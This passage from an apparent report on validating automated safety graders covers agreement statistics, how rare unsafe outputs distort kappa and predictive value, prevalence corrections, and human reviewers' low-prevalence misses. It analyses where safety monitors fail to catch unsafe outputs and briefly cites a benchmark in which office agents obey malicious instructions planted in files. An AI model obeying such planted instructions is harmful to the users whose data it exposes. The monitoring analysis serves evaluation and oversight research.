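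*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) checked an automated grader for both kinds of error by having annotators review 76 responses that the grader had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. The annotators relabelled 11.33% of the "unsafe" responses as safe and disagreed less often with the "safe" verdicts, which supports the paper's view that the grader errs on the side of caution.

#### Estimating accuracy without a key

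It is sometimes possible to estimate how accurate graders are without knowing any of the right answers. The formula for independent errors shows why. If $G_{ab}$ is the agreement between two graders with accuracies $a$ and $b$, the formula rearranges to

$$2G_{ab} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Three graders give three agreement figures, which are enough to find three unknown accuracies. Suppose the system agrees with the key on 86% of cases and with a third reviewer on 77%, while the key and the reviewer agree on 74%. Then

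$$(2a-1)^2 = \frac{(2G_{ab}-1)(2G_{ac}-1)}{2G_{bc}-1} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.54}{0.48} = 0.81$$

If all three do better than guessing, the calculation gives an accuracy of 95% for the system, 90% for the key and 80% for the reviewer.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a much more general method for patient records, where observers may choose among several answers and each observer can have a different rate for each kind of error. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers and estimates how often each observer departs from it. It then uses those error rates to revise the guess, giving more weight to the more reliable observers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

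Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different prevalences. Results from one population give three independent proportions but involve five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence. If the tests' error rates stay the same, the second population adds three proportions and only one unknown, for a total of six proportions and six unknowns. An AI evaluator could use ordinary conversations as one population and adversarially selected cases as the other. The spectrum effect makes this risky, because a grader's error rates may differ between the two populations.

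Both methods also assume that errors are independent given the true answer. If the system in the example copies the key, the three agreement figures become 100%, 74% and 74%. The calculation then puts the accuracy of the system and the key at 100%, and lowers the independent reviewer's from 80% to 74%. The six proportions can't reveal the mistake either, because estimating six unknowns uses all of them and leaves none to test the assumption. And if experts disagree on principle, as the psychiatrists did over disclaimers, there may be no single true answer to estimate.

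#### Waiting for outcomes

Evaluators can sometimes use later events instead of expert opinion. They could check triage advice against what turned out to be wrong with the patient, or an agent's plan against whether the agent deleted the files. But follow-up rarely covers everyone. Walter observes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that researchers usually seek confirmation only for people with at least one positive result.

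The same happens when a developer investigates only the outputs that a grader flags. In the invented table of 1,000 outputs at the start, the developer would confirm that 90 of the 99 flagged outputs were unsafe, but would never find the 10 unsafe ones that the grader missed. The developer could calculate the positive predictive value but not the sensitivity. Outcomes also depend on luck, since a patient may ignore dangerous advice or die after receiving good advice, and nobody would choose to wait for the outcome when the possible harm is among the worst.

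### Agreeing as well as experts do

When the correct answers can't be determined, evaluators often argue that an automated grader is valid because it agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another. This argument is partly right. If all errors are independent and every expert has accuracy $b$, two experts agree in $b^2 + (1-b)^2$ of cases, and a grader with accuracy $a$ agrees with an expert in $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. As long as the experts do better than guessing, these rates are equal only if $a = b$. Equal agreement therefore implies equal accuracy even when the experts are fallible, but only if errors are independent.

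The automated grader for the NOHARM benchmark passes this test. Wu and colleagues compared it with three physicians on 1,410 labels, each recording whether a plan addressed a listed action fully, partly or not at all. The average weighted κ was 0.804 between the grader and the physicians and 0.784 among the physicians. When the researchers replaced the model that does the final review, the grader's average κ with the physicians was 0.816 using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.801 using Gemini 3.1 Pro.

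The agreement is good evidence that the grader can match a plan to a list, but little evidence that it can judge harm, because a panel of physicians had already decided how harmful each error would be. Wu and colleagues cite the agreement in their discussion as further support for their treatment of severe harm, but a grader could match every action correctly even if the severity ratings were wrong.

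For VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test, Bentley and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 between the automated grader, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' consensus, and 0.77 between individual clinicians. The higher figure doesn't show that GPT-4o grades better than a clinician, because a consensus of three clinicians is more stable than one clinician's ratings.

In an invented example, three clinicians each independently give the right yes-or-no verdict 85% of the time. Any two of them agree on 74.5% of verdicts, and their majority is right on about 94%. A grader that is independently right 80% of the time agrees with the majority on 76%. The grader is less accurate than every clinician, but comparing the two agreement rates makes it appear to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

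A fair comparison is between the grader, GPT-4o, and individual clinicians. GPT-4o differed from a clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, while clinicians differed from one another in 229 of 1,350. Adding GPT-4o to the clinicians as an extra rater gave an alpha of 0.76, almost the same as without it. These results support a more modest version of the claim, that GPT-4o was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with each other.

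A grader with higher agreement does not necessarily catch more dangerous replies. Bentley and colleagues tested four models as graders and measured the share of replies with a consensus verdict of "high potential for harm" that each one caught. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha (0.82) but caught the fewest, 77.4%. GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and caught the most, 84.9%. The differences in alpha are small enough to be chance, but an evaluator who chose the grader with the highest alpha would have chosen the one that missed the most.

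### Shared errors and low ceilings

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that graders and experts make errors independently. An automated grader has learned from text that experts wrote, so it may have absorbed their mistakes, in which case its agreement with them overstates its accuracy. Graders may also share errors with one another. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of personalised safety in models that process images and text, used GPT-5 as its grader. GPT-5's agreement (κ) was 0.680 with human annotators, 0.822 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.831 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper treats the agreement between models as evidence that GPT-5 is reliable and unbiased, but the models could share a bias that the humans lack.

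Noisy annotators could also produce the same pattern. If each model were right 95% of the time and each human 85%, with independent errors, two models would agree on 90.5% of yes-or-no verdicts, while a model and a human would agree on 81.5%. The agreement figures alone can't show which explanation is right. Blinded experts could help determine this by reviewing the cases where all the models disagree with the annotators, along with a sample of the rest.

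Some evidence suggests that models have similar tendencies. In the peer review study, Kim and colleagues found that criticisms overlapped by 21.0% between pairs of AI reviewers and 3.1% between pairs of humans. The AI reviewers had similar instructions, which may explain part of this difference, and two reviewers can also make the same criticism because it is correct. Even so, a second model is probably a less independent check than a second expert.

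Using a larger panel of models reduces the effect of some biases. *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) had five models score medical answers for harm and took the median. Gemma 3 27B's social harm scores averaged about twice the panel's mean, while Qwen2.5-Coder 7B's factual harm scores averaged 0.4 times the mean. The median limits the influence of a single outlier, but if three of the five models make the same mistake, the median will reflect it.

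Matching experts also means little if the experts are poor judges. Two experts who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, agree on only 58% of yes-or-no verdicts. A grader that agrees with each of them just as often is also wrong on three cases in ten. However, NOHARM's physicians and VERA-MH's clinicians agreed fairly well, so neither study set a very low standard. Where no better judge exists, a grader as good as one expert may be a reasonable substitute for that expert, though this doesn't show that its verdicts are right.

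A good grader can look bad when the human experts it is compared with agree almost perfectly. On one track of *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which tests whether AI models for robots recognise and respond to risks, κ between human graders ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across four checks. κ for GPT-5 ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 and was below the human figure on all four. GPT-5 therefore fails if the standard is to agree as well as the humans do, while NOHARM's grader passes with 0.804. The tasks differ, so this doesn't make GPT-5 the better grader, but it shows that passing depends as much on the experts as on the grader.

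### What an average can hide

Most outputs in a test may be easy to grade, and these can dominate the agreement figure. In an invented example, experts are right on 99% of 900 easy cases and 80% of 100 hard ones, with independent errors, so two experts agree on about 95% of all cases. A grader that is as accurate as the experts on the easy cases but tosses a coin on the hard ones still agrees with an expert on about 93%.

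Evaluators can also raise measured agreement by leaving out cases on which experts disagree. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that operate computers, had two annotators judge 216 records of agents' actions and compared its automated grader with their verdicts only on the 210 where they agreed. Including the other six could lower the agreement by at most about three percentage points, so the exclusion matters little here. It would matter much more on a test where experts often disagree.

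*MME-Safety* (2026) describes GPT-4o's judgement as "comparable to human experts" because it matched annotators' majority votes 92.35% of the time, with an average κ of 0.790. But for whether a response was relevant, κ was only 0.630 despite high agreement, because nearly all the responses were relevant. κ can be low for the same reason when unsafe outputs are rare. Judging whether GPT-4o is comparable to the experts also requires knowing how often a single annotator matches the majority.

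Defenders of these checks can argue that a random sample should contain many easy cases because real use does. This is a good reason to report average agreement and to report agreement on hard cases separately. On VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues found that the GPT-4o grader agreed with clinicians more closely when the simulated user was at imminent risk or spoke openly about the risk. Conversations in which users only hint at suicidal thoughts are harder to grade, and a chatbot is also more likely to fail these users.

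A high average can also hide a consistent difference in standards. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 455 innocent-sounding questions, each paired with a picture that shows the danger. In one, a user asks whether the breeze on a balcony will carry away the smell of a cat's litter box, and the picture shows a high-rise balcony from which the cat could fall. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B graded each answer from 0 to 2 for recognising the risk, for the safety of its consequences and for effectiveness. Three annotators with expertise in AI safety then scored answers to 100 randomly chosen pairs and settled their differences by consensus.

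| | GPT-5.1's answers | Gemini 3 Pro's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for safety, by experts | 45% | 37% |
| Zero for safety, by automated grading | 28% | 26% |
| Zero for recognising the risk, by experts | 49% | 34% |
| Zero for recognising the risk, by automated grading | 42% | 30% |

Wen and colleagues report that the automated grading was 86.5% consistent with the experts' grading, and conclude that the automated scores are a dependable proxy. Yet on safety, the experts failed GPT-5.1 about 1.6 times as often as the automated graders did. The researchers noticed that the automated graders sometimes gave high scores for recognising the risk just because an answer contained safety-related words, while the experts penalised answers that buried a critical warning at the end of long, helpful-sounding paragraphs.

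Given their overall distributions, the automated and expert scores could match on at most 88% of ratings. If the 86.5% agreement figure counts exact matches, nearly all the disagreements on each criterion ran in one direction, and a larger sample wouldn't average them out. Using the automated scores to estimate how often GPT-5.1 is unsafe would give a figure that is too low by the experts' standard.

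The experts' standard seems better, because a user may act before reaching the last paragraph. But it isn't entirely clear which warnings would meet it. In the balcony case, Gemini 3 Pro put its warning about the cat in a note at the end of its answer, and Wen and colleagues present this as a success. A rubric that specified how prominent a warning has to be would give both the experts and the automated graders a clearer standard to apply.

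### Related styles and new models

An automated grader may favour answers from its own family of models, or answers written in a style like its own. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa used a panel of five models, one of which, Ministral-14B, had also written the answers being graded. Taking the median score limits the effect of one lenient grader, but they could easily have left Ministral-14B off the panel.

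NOHARM's checks with graders from rival companies make favouritism towards one company unlikely. The models' ranking also barely changed when Wu and colleagues penalised long answers. But neither test can rule out a bias that all language models share, such as favouring answers that spell everything out. To compare physicians with models, the grader has to grade a doctor's terse note as accurately as a model's tidy list, and a single κ can't show whether it does.

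On VERA-MH, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus most on conversations with GPT-4o itself (alpha 0.92) and least on conversations with Gemini 3 (0.71). Favouritism probably doesn't explain this, because grading its own replies leniently would have lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the clinicians on those conversations. The clinicians also agreed with one another most on GPT-4o's conversations, which suggests that these were easier to grade. Bentley and colleagues still advise against letting a model be the only grader of its own family, and suggest pooling the results of several models.

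The drop from 0.92 to 0.71 is more worrying as evidence about new models. Each figure comes from only 30 conversations, but the confidence intervals (0.87 to 0.96 and 0.59 to 0.81) don't overlap. If new chatbots write more of the long, broad replies that the clinicians also struggled to grade consistently, a grader validated on older chatbots may do worse on the new ones.

Replacing the grader with a newer model can also make grading less accurate. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026), a benchmark of safety in daily life, found that models in the GPT-5 series were less accurate graders than the older GPT-4o because they put too much weight on whether a response strictly violated the safety warning. VERA-MH offers some reassurance, since its four graders had similar alphas (0.77 to 0.82) against the clinicians' consensus. Each also gave nearly the same verdicts when it graded the conversations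 five times, though a grader can make the same mistake every time. An evaluator who changes the grader, or uses it on a new kind of model, needs to have experts label a fresh sample with enough hard cases to show where the grader fails.

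## How rare unsafe outputs distort agreement and detection figures

Evaluators who have experts check a grader usually choose a set with plenty of unsafe outputs, because otherwise the experts would have little to find. Unsafe outputs are much rarer in ordinary use. For example, OpenAI's graders found harassing content in about 70 of every 100,000 GPT-5.1 replies. Several of the most common agreement and detection figures are uninformative at such low rates, so they can't support the chain's fifth premise, that the grading would have caught unsafe outputs even if they are rare.

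### The same grader with fewer unsafe outputs

The invented grader in the two-by-two table had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, on a set where one output in ten was unsafe. Suppose it now grades 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are unsafe, with the same error rates. It flags 90 of the unsafe outputs and 999 of the 99,900 safe ones.

| | 1,000 outputs, 100 unsafe | 100,000 outputs, 100 unsafe |
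|---|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Safe outputs flagged | 9 | 999 |
| True rate of unsafe outputs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Apparent rate (share flagged) | 9.9% | 1.09% |
| Positive predictive value | 91% | 8% |
| Raw agreement with the truth | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.89 | 0.15 |

Positive predictive value falls sharply because the second set has the same number of unsafe outputs but 111 times as many safe ones, and so 111 times as many false alarms. A flag multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 90 for this grader. Odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only about 1 to 11.

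The apparent rate of unsafe outputs is too high for the same reason. Most of the 1,089 flags are false alarms, so a developer who reported the share of outputs flagged as the share that are unsafe would overstate that rate elevenfold.

Raw agreement rises slightly because safe outputs are easy to grade correctly and nearly all outputs are now safe. Even a grader that never flagged anything would reach 99.9% agreement.

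κ falls because agreement by chance is now almost complete. The grader leaves 98.911% of outputs unflagged and 99.9% of outputs are safe, so

$$p_e = 0.01089 \times 0.001 + 0.98911 \times 0.999 \approx 0.98813$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.98991 - 0.98813}{1 - 0.98813} \approx 0.15$$

The grader disagrees with the truth on 1.01% of outputs, which is only 15% less than the 1.19% expected by chance.

The grader hasn't changed, and the κ values of 0.89 and 0.15 are both correct for the sets they were measured on. The second is low because the grader's flags are a poor guide to which of these 100,000 outputs are unsafe. It is a mistake to measure κ on a set rich in unsafe outputs and then quote it as a measure of how the grader performs in use.

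Some statisticians prefer Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) because it doesn't depend on prevalence. J is 0.89 for both sets. But J gives both kinds of error equal weight, and they aren't equally important when unsafe outputs are rare. A grader with a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 90% also has a J of 0.89. On the second set it would catch 99 unsafe outputs and raise 9,990 false alarms, so its positive predictive value would be 1%. Readers therefore need sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the prevalence in the set where the grader will be used.

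### Working back to the true rate

If an evaluator knows how often a grader errs, they can correct the apparent rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard method in 1978, for medical screening tests. Flags come from two sources, unsafe outputs that the grader catches and safe outputs that it mistakes for unsafe ones. If $\pi$ is the true rate, $p$ the apparent rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, then

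$$p = \pi \, Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp) = \pi\,(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator removes the expected false alarms from the apparent rate, and the denominator, which is Youden's J, adjusts for the rest of the grader's errors. For the 100,000 outputs,

$$\pi = \frac{0.01089 + 0.99 - 1}{0.90 + 0.99 - 1} = \frac{0.00089}{0.89} = 0.001$$

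This matches the true rate of 0.1% only because the example used the exact specificity. If the evaluator's validation study had estimated specificity at 98.9% instead of 99%, the numerator would be 0.01089 − 0.011, and the estimated share of unsafe outputs would be −0.012%, which is impossible. If the study had estimated specificity at 99.1%, the estimated share would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate.

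Sensitivity matters much less. If the evaluator assumed a sensitivity of 80% when it was really 90%, the estimate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%. When unsafe outputs are rare, an error of 0.1 percentage points in specificity distorts the estimate more than an error of 10 points in sensitivity. Estimating a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 points takes about 38,000 labelled safe outputs, far more than most validation studies have.

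*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the correction for automated graders and adds a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty in both the main sample and the validation labels. This improves on reporting the apparent rate alone. The interval excludes values below 0 or above 1, which is reasonable because a rate can't be negative. But a negative estimate is the best sign that the specificity was wrong, and reporting only "0%" hides it, so it would be better to publish the negative figure too.

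### What the automated verdicts add

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many automated verdicts with a few expert labels. It starts with the apparent rate and subtracts the average difference between the grader's verdicts and the experts' on a random subset. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this method's estimates vary less than Rogan-Gladen estimates, provided the experts' subset is a random part of the same sample.

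When unsafe outputs are rare, it may not be worth using either method. Suppose experts correctly label a random 10,000 of the 100,000 outputs in the invented example. By the formulas that Chen and colleagues give, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 0.12 percentage points with the Rogan-Gladen correction and 0.11 with prediction-powered inference. If the evaluator ignores the grader and counts the unsafe outputs among the 10,000, the standard error is only about 0.03 points. Both methods do worse because the grader's false alarms add more noise than its verdicts on the other 90,000 outputs remove. A tuned version of prediction-powered inference adjusts the weight given to the grader, but in this example that weight is so small that the result is almost the same as the experts' count.

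The grader is much more useful for choosing which outputs the experts read. For the same number of expert readings, they could check all 1,089 flagged outputs and a random sample of 8,911 unflagged ones, then use the sample to estimate how many unsafe outputs the grader missed. The standard error of the estimated unsafe rate would fall to about 0.01 percentage points. The estimate of missed outputs would still be rough, because the sample would include only about one of the ten that exist.

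### Pinterest's validation sample

Pinterest uses a more elaborate form of this idea to measure what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for over a year. The system draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. A language model labels each sampled item, and the calculation gives less weight to items that were more likely to be selected. The risk score affects which items the model labels but doesn't count as evidence that an item breaks the rules.

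Using the risk scores made the share of violating items in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone, depending on the policy. In a simulation, less accurate scores widened the confidence intervals but left the estimates almost unbiased.

The validation step is the most relevant to expert comparisons. Pinterest draws a random subsample of each day's items, using the same design as for the main sample, and human reviewers check it. Dobi and colleagues explain that a validation set chosen for convenience gives the wrong error rates if the language model labels popular or risky content less accurately. This is another example of the spectrum effect, since most false alarms come from borderline material.

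Dobi and colleagues make the same point about false alarms as the invented example. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to reduce false positives, while keeping sensitivity above a minimum level. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate internally, and applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

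That rule makes sense for a grader with few false alarms. But the invented grader's false positive rate is about 92% of the measured rate, so following the rule would mean applying the correction when a small error in specificity can turn the estimate negative. Reducing the grader's false alarms would be a better remedy than correcting its estimate.

When a measured rate rises unexpectedly, Pinterest's staff check it by relabeling the same items and sending the most influential ones to experts. This is a good way to find false alarms, but a team that investigated only rises would never find the violations its grader had started to miss. Outsiders can't judge how accurate Pinterest's figures are because the company keeps the actual rates and the grader's quality on each policy confidential.

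### A checker that reported nothing

The correction can't help if the automated verdicts contain no information about the problem. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check reported no failures in a batch of 100 test conversations, but a person who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, many involving the agent losing track of the order over several turns.

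When the apparent rate is zero, the formula's numerator is $Sp - 1$, which can't be positive, so the corrected rate is zero or less regardless of the true rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a check that never reports a failure provides no information about how common failures are.

A result of zero is uninformative only when the check's sensitivity is unknown or close to zero. If a check is known to catch 90% of defective conversations and finds none in a sample of 100, the true defect rate is probably below about 3.3%. If it catches only 20%, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

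In this study, sensitivity was close to zero because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule. A language model also graded each conversation for quality, but nobody had connected its grades to the check. In a later set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or with confirming an order, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because the rubric had no suitable category. None of the 125 conversations failed the check.

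The case is therefore weaker evidence about language models' ability to spot defects than the paper's title suggests. But it is good evidence that evaluators should test the whole system that produces a verdict, because an accurate grader is no use if its warnings don't reach the result. The test conversations also deliberately included many of the situations that the check handled badly, so the defects were probably more common than they would be with real customers.

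κ can be much lower than raw agreement even when defects are moderately common. In a separate check of the human reading, two annotators independently read 80 conversations and agreed on 90% of them about whether there was a defect, but κ was only 0.61 because they would have agreed on 74% by chance. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Zhang and colleagues found that in seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a real defect. The human count of 23 in the earlier batch came from a single analyst, so it is probably too low.

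### Sharing one correction between two models

Expert labels are expensive, so an evaluator comparing two models may want to measure a grader's error rates once and use them to correct both models' results. Lee and colleagues show that this correction stays valid when the validation set has a different mix of right and wrong answers from the test set, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. If the verdict also depends on which model wrote the answer, one set of error rates can't be right for both models.

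Suppose two models each produce unsafe outputs 0.1% of the time. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% on both, but a specificity of 99% on the first model and 98.8% on the second, perhaps because the second discusses dangerous subjects at greater length. The grader therefore flags 1.09% of the first model's outputs and 1.29% of the second's. An evaluator who corrects both rates using the sensitivity and specificity measured on the first model gets 0.10% and 0.32%, so the second model appears to produce unsafe outputs about three times as often as the first, although their true rates are the same.

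Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this kind of error grows in proportion to 1/J, because the correction divides by J. A J of 0.1 magnifies any mismatch in the error rates tenfold. Fiedler's main example uses biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The same formula applies, although the answers are classed as correct or incorrect instead of safe or unsafe.

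Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on these questions was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Both automated graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Mistral Large, for example, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in percentage points (true lead: 4.8) | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
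| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One shared Rogan-Gladen correction | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| A separate Rogan-Gladen correction for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse. Its 95% confidence intervals lay entirely below zero, so an evaluator would have been confident in the wrong winner. Separate corrections avoided this false confidence, but their intervals were too wide to be useful (from −63.5 to +52.8 points for Mistral Large). Prediction-powered inference gave the correct direction but overstated the lead by roughly nine or ten points.

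In biology, the problem was clear from the grader's error rates. The mathematics results are more worrying because the two models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J between them was small enough to be chance, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, with intervals that excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in error rates therefore doesn't justify using the same rates for both models, especially when the models are close in accuracy.

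Fiedler recommends publishing sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and weakening the claim when these figures are poor. This is good advice, and it applies even more when models are compared with humans, because a grader's error rates may differ between chatbots' answers and doctors' notes.

### High agreement in two published validations

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, 2026) presents ASTRA, a system for detecting eight kinds of risky behaviour in conversations between users and AI therapists. Three clinicians wrote 100 test conversations. Two raters labelled them, a third settled disagreements, and a prompted GPT-5 judged the same conversations. Over the whole set, accuracy was above 0.90 for every behaviour and κ ranged from 0.74 to 1.00.

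Judging by the published confidence intervals, each behaviour appears in roughly 13 to 25 of the 100 conversations. This is a sensible design for a first test, but the accuracy and κ figures reflect performance when these behaviours are common.

ASTRA detected rude or otherwise inappropriate remarks by the AI therapist with a sensitivity of 68%, a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 94%. If such remarks occurred in one conversation per thousand and the error rates stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall to about 6%, although accuracy would still be about 99%.

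ASTRA did best with users who showed signs of self-harm, finding every case, including the subtle ones, with no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the 95% interval for specificity runs from 95% to 100%. At one case per thousand conversations, only about 2% of alerts would be correct if specificity were 95%, compared with all of them if it were 100%. The study therefore doesn't show whether the alerts would be useful or so often wrong that staff would soon learn to ignore them.

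High accuracy also obscures how many failures ASTRA misses. ASTRA was 94% accurate in judging the AI therapist's responses to users' thoughts of self-harm, but it missed about a quarter of the bad responses. The sensitivity column shows this directly, so the weakness has nothing to do with how rare failures are.

Szoke acknowledges that real risk behaviours have low base rates and cautions that the results don't show ASTRA is ready for use. Szoke also suggests that a safety monitor might reasonably lean towards false alarms, as a smoke detector does. That is right if missing a suicidal user is far worse than an unnecessary review, but the number of unnecessary reviews depends on specificity in ordinary conversations, which nobody has measured yet.

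*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a different problem, because almost all the cases available for validation belong to one class. It tests whether AI agents that do office work obey malicious instructions planted in files and messages. Fixed rules decide 94% of the safety checks, and a language model decides the rest, such as whether an email revealed the user's original request.

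To validate the language model's safety verdicts, one person labelled 20 cases without seeing the model's answers. The person and the model agreed on all 20, so κ was 1.000. But in 18 cases the model had decided that the attack met the criterion. Yang and colleagues explain that the other two were the only negative decisions in the eligible records.

The model got both of its negative decisions right, but two cases can't rule out an accuracy as low as 16% on such decisions. Changing the human label on one of them would have lowered κ from 1.000 to 0.64, and changing both would have lowered it to 0. Reporting κ to three decimal places therefore suggests more precision than the data support. This uncertainty matters less for the benchmark than it might, because the model decides few of the safety checks.

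The evaluation relies more on the language model to decide whether an agent ever saw the malicious instruction. Yang and colleagues checked 20 positive and 20 negative decisions against a human annotator, who agreed with 38 of them, for a κ of 0.900. In the main evaluation, however, the model made 42 positive and 384 negative decisions, so the effect of the two disagreements depends on which group they came from.

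If both came from the positive decisions, κ on the actual mix would be about 0.94. If both came from the negative ones, it would be about 0.64, and the model would have missed nearly half of the exposures left for it to find. The overall figures of 95% and 0.900 are the same either way. Balanced sampling works well for studying a rare verdict, but the evaluator then has to report the errors in each group and weight them by how often each verdict occurs.

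### People also miss more when targets are rare

In visual search studies, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This suggests that experts also miss a larger share of unsafe outputs when those outputs are rare, but the calculations so far assume that experts spot them equally well whether they are common or rare.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people miss 40% or more of targets in some experiments where targets appear in 10% of trials or fewer.

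Specialists also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative mammography cases to a hospital's normal breast cancer screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in normal practice than in the later session.

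This is strong evidence because the cases were the same, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the result. But the later session may have differed in other ways. For example, radiologists who know they are in a study might concentrate harder, whatever the prevalence.

The effect has several explanations. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of images of skin lesions, attributes it largely to a change in criterion, in which people demand stronger evidence before they report a target, so they miss more but usually raise fewer false alarms. They also tend to give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead emphasises lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence. The explanations can all be partly true, but they call for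 different remedies, since a clearer definition of "unsafe" won't help someone whose mind has wandered.

#### Contrary findings from radiology

Some radiology studies found no loss of accuracy when readers expected fewer abnormalities. *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, a conference abstract on bowel scans by Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, summarises earlier eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays. In those studies, radiologists who expected more abnormalities looked at the images for longer but were no more accurate.

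*An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* describes two studies by Reed and colleagues, each with 22 experienced radiologists. Every set of 30 X-rays contained 15 abnormal ones, but the researchers told the radiologists beforehand that 9, 15 or 22 were abnormal. The average time the radiologists spent on a normal image rose from 8–10 seconds when they were told 9 to 17–18 seconds when they were told 22.

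These results show that expectations alone can change how long experts look without necessarily changing what they find. They are weaker evidence against the low-prevalence effect in real screening, where North American radiologists find three or four cancers per 1,000 women. The lowest prevalence the researchers told participants to expect was 30%. Half the images were always abnormal, so participants saw abnormal X-rays regularly, while a radiologist who is screening may see none all morning.

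Feedback may also change the effect. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people judged images of blood cells. Those who started with feedback on their answers were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but this pattern reversed when the feedback stopped. Psychologists have also found that people sometimes widen a category when clear examples become rare, and so start to flag milder cases. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of these shifts.

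This matters for AI safety because reviewers of chatbot conversations seldom learn whether a verdict was right. Rarity may not always make them more lenient. The experiments also used pictures, and reading a long conversation may be different. Reviewers who see hundreds of harmless replies in a row will probably miss more of the dangerous ones, but these studies don't show how many more.

#### Experts tested on sets rich in unsafe cases

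If the effect carries over, an expert baseline from a set where half the outputs are unsafe will overstate the share of unsafe outputs that experts catch in routine review. Suppose experts catch 90% of unsafe outputs in such a test and an automated monitor catches 85%, so the monitor looks worse. If the experts' rate falls to 70% when unsafe outputs are rare and the monitor's stays at 85%, the monitor would be the better choice for routine use. A grader that reads each output in a separate session isn't influenced by the harmless outputs before it, so its judgments are less likely to drift, although the spectrum effect could still change its error rates.

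Rarity can also make the reference standard less accurate. If experts review a random sample of ordinary conversations and miss 30% of the unsafe ones, some of the grader's correct flags will count as false alarms. The grader will then appear less specific than it is, and the Rogan-Gladen correction will remove truly unsafe conversations from the estimate.

A validation sample drawn like Pinterest's gives the right error rates if the human labels are correct, but reviewers find it harder to stay attentive and label correctly when a sample contains very few violations. Oversampling risky items, as Pinterest does, reduces this problem because reviewers see more violations. Having two people read each item independently should also help.

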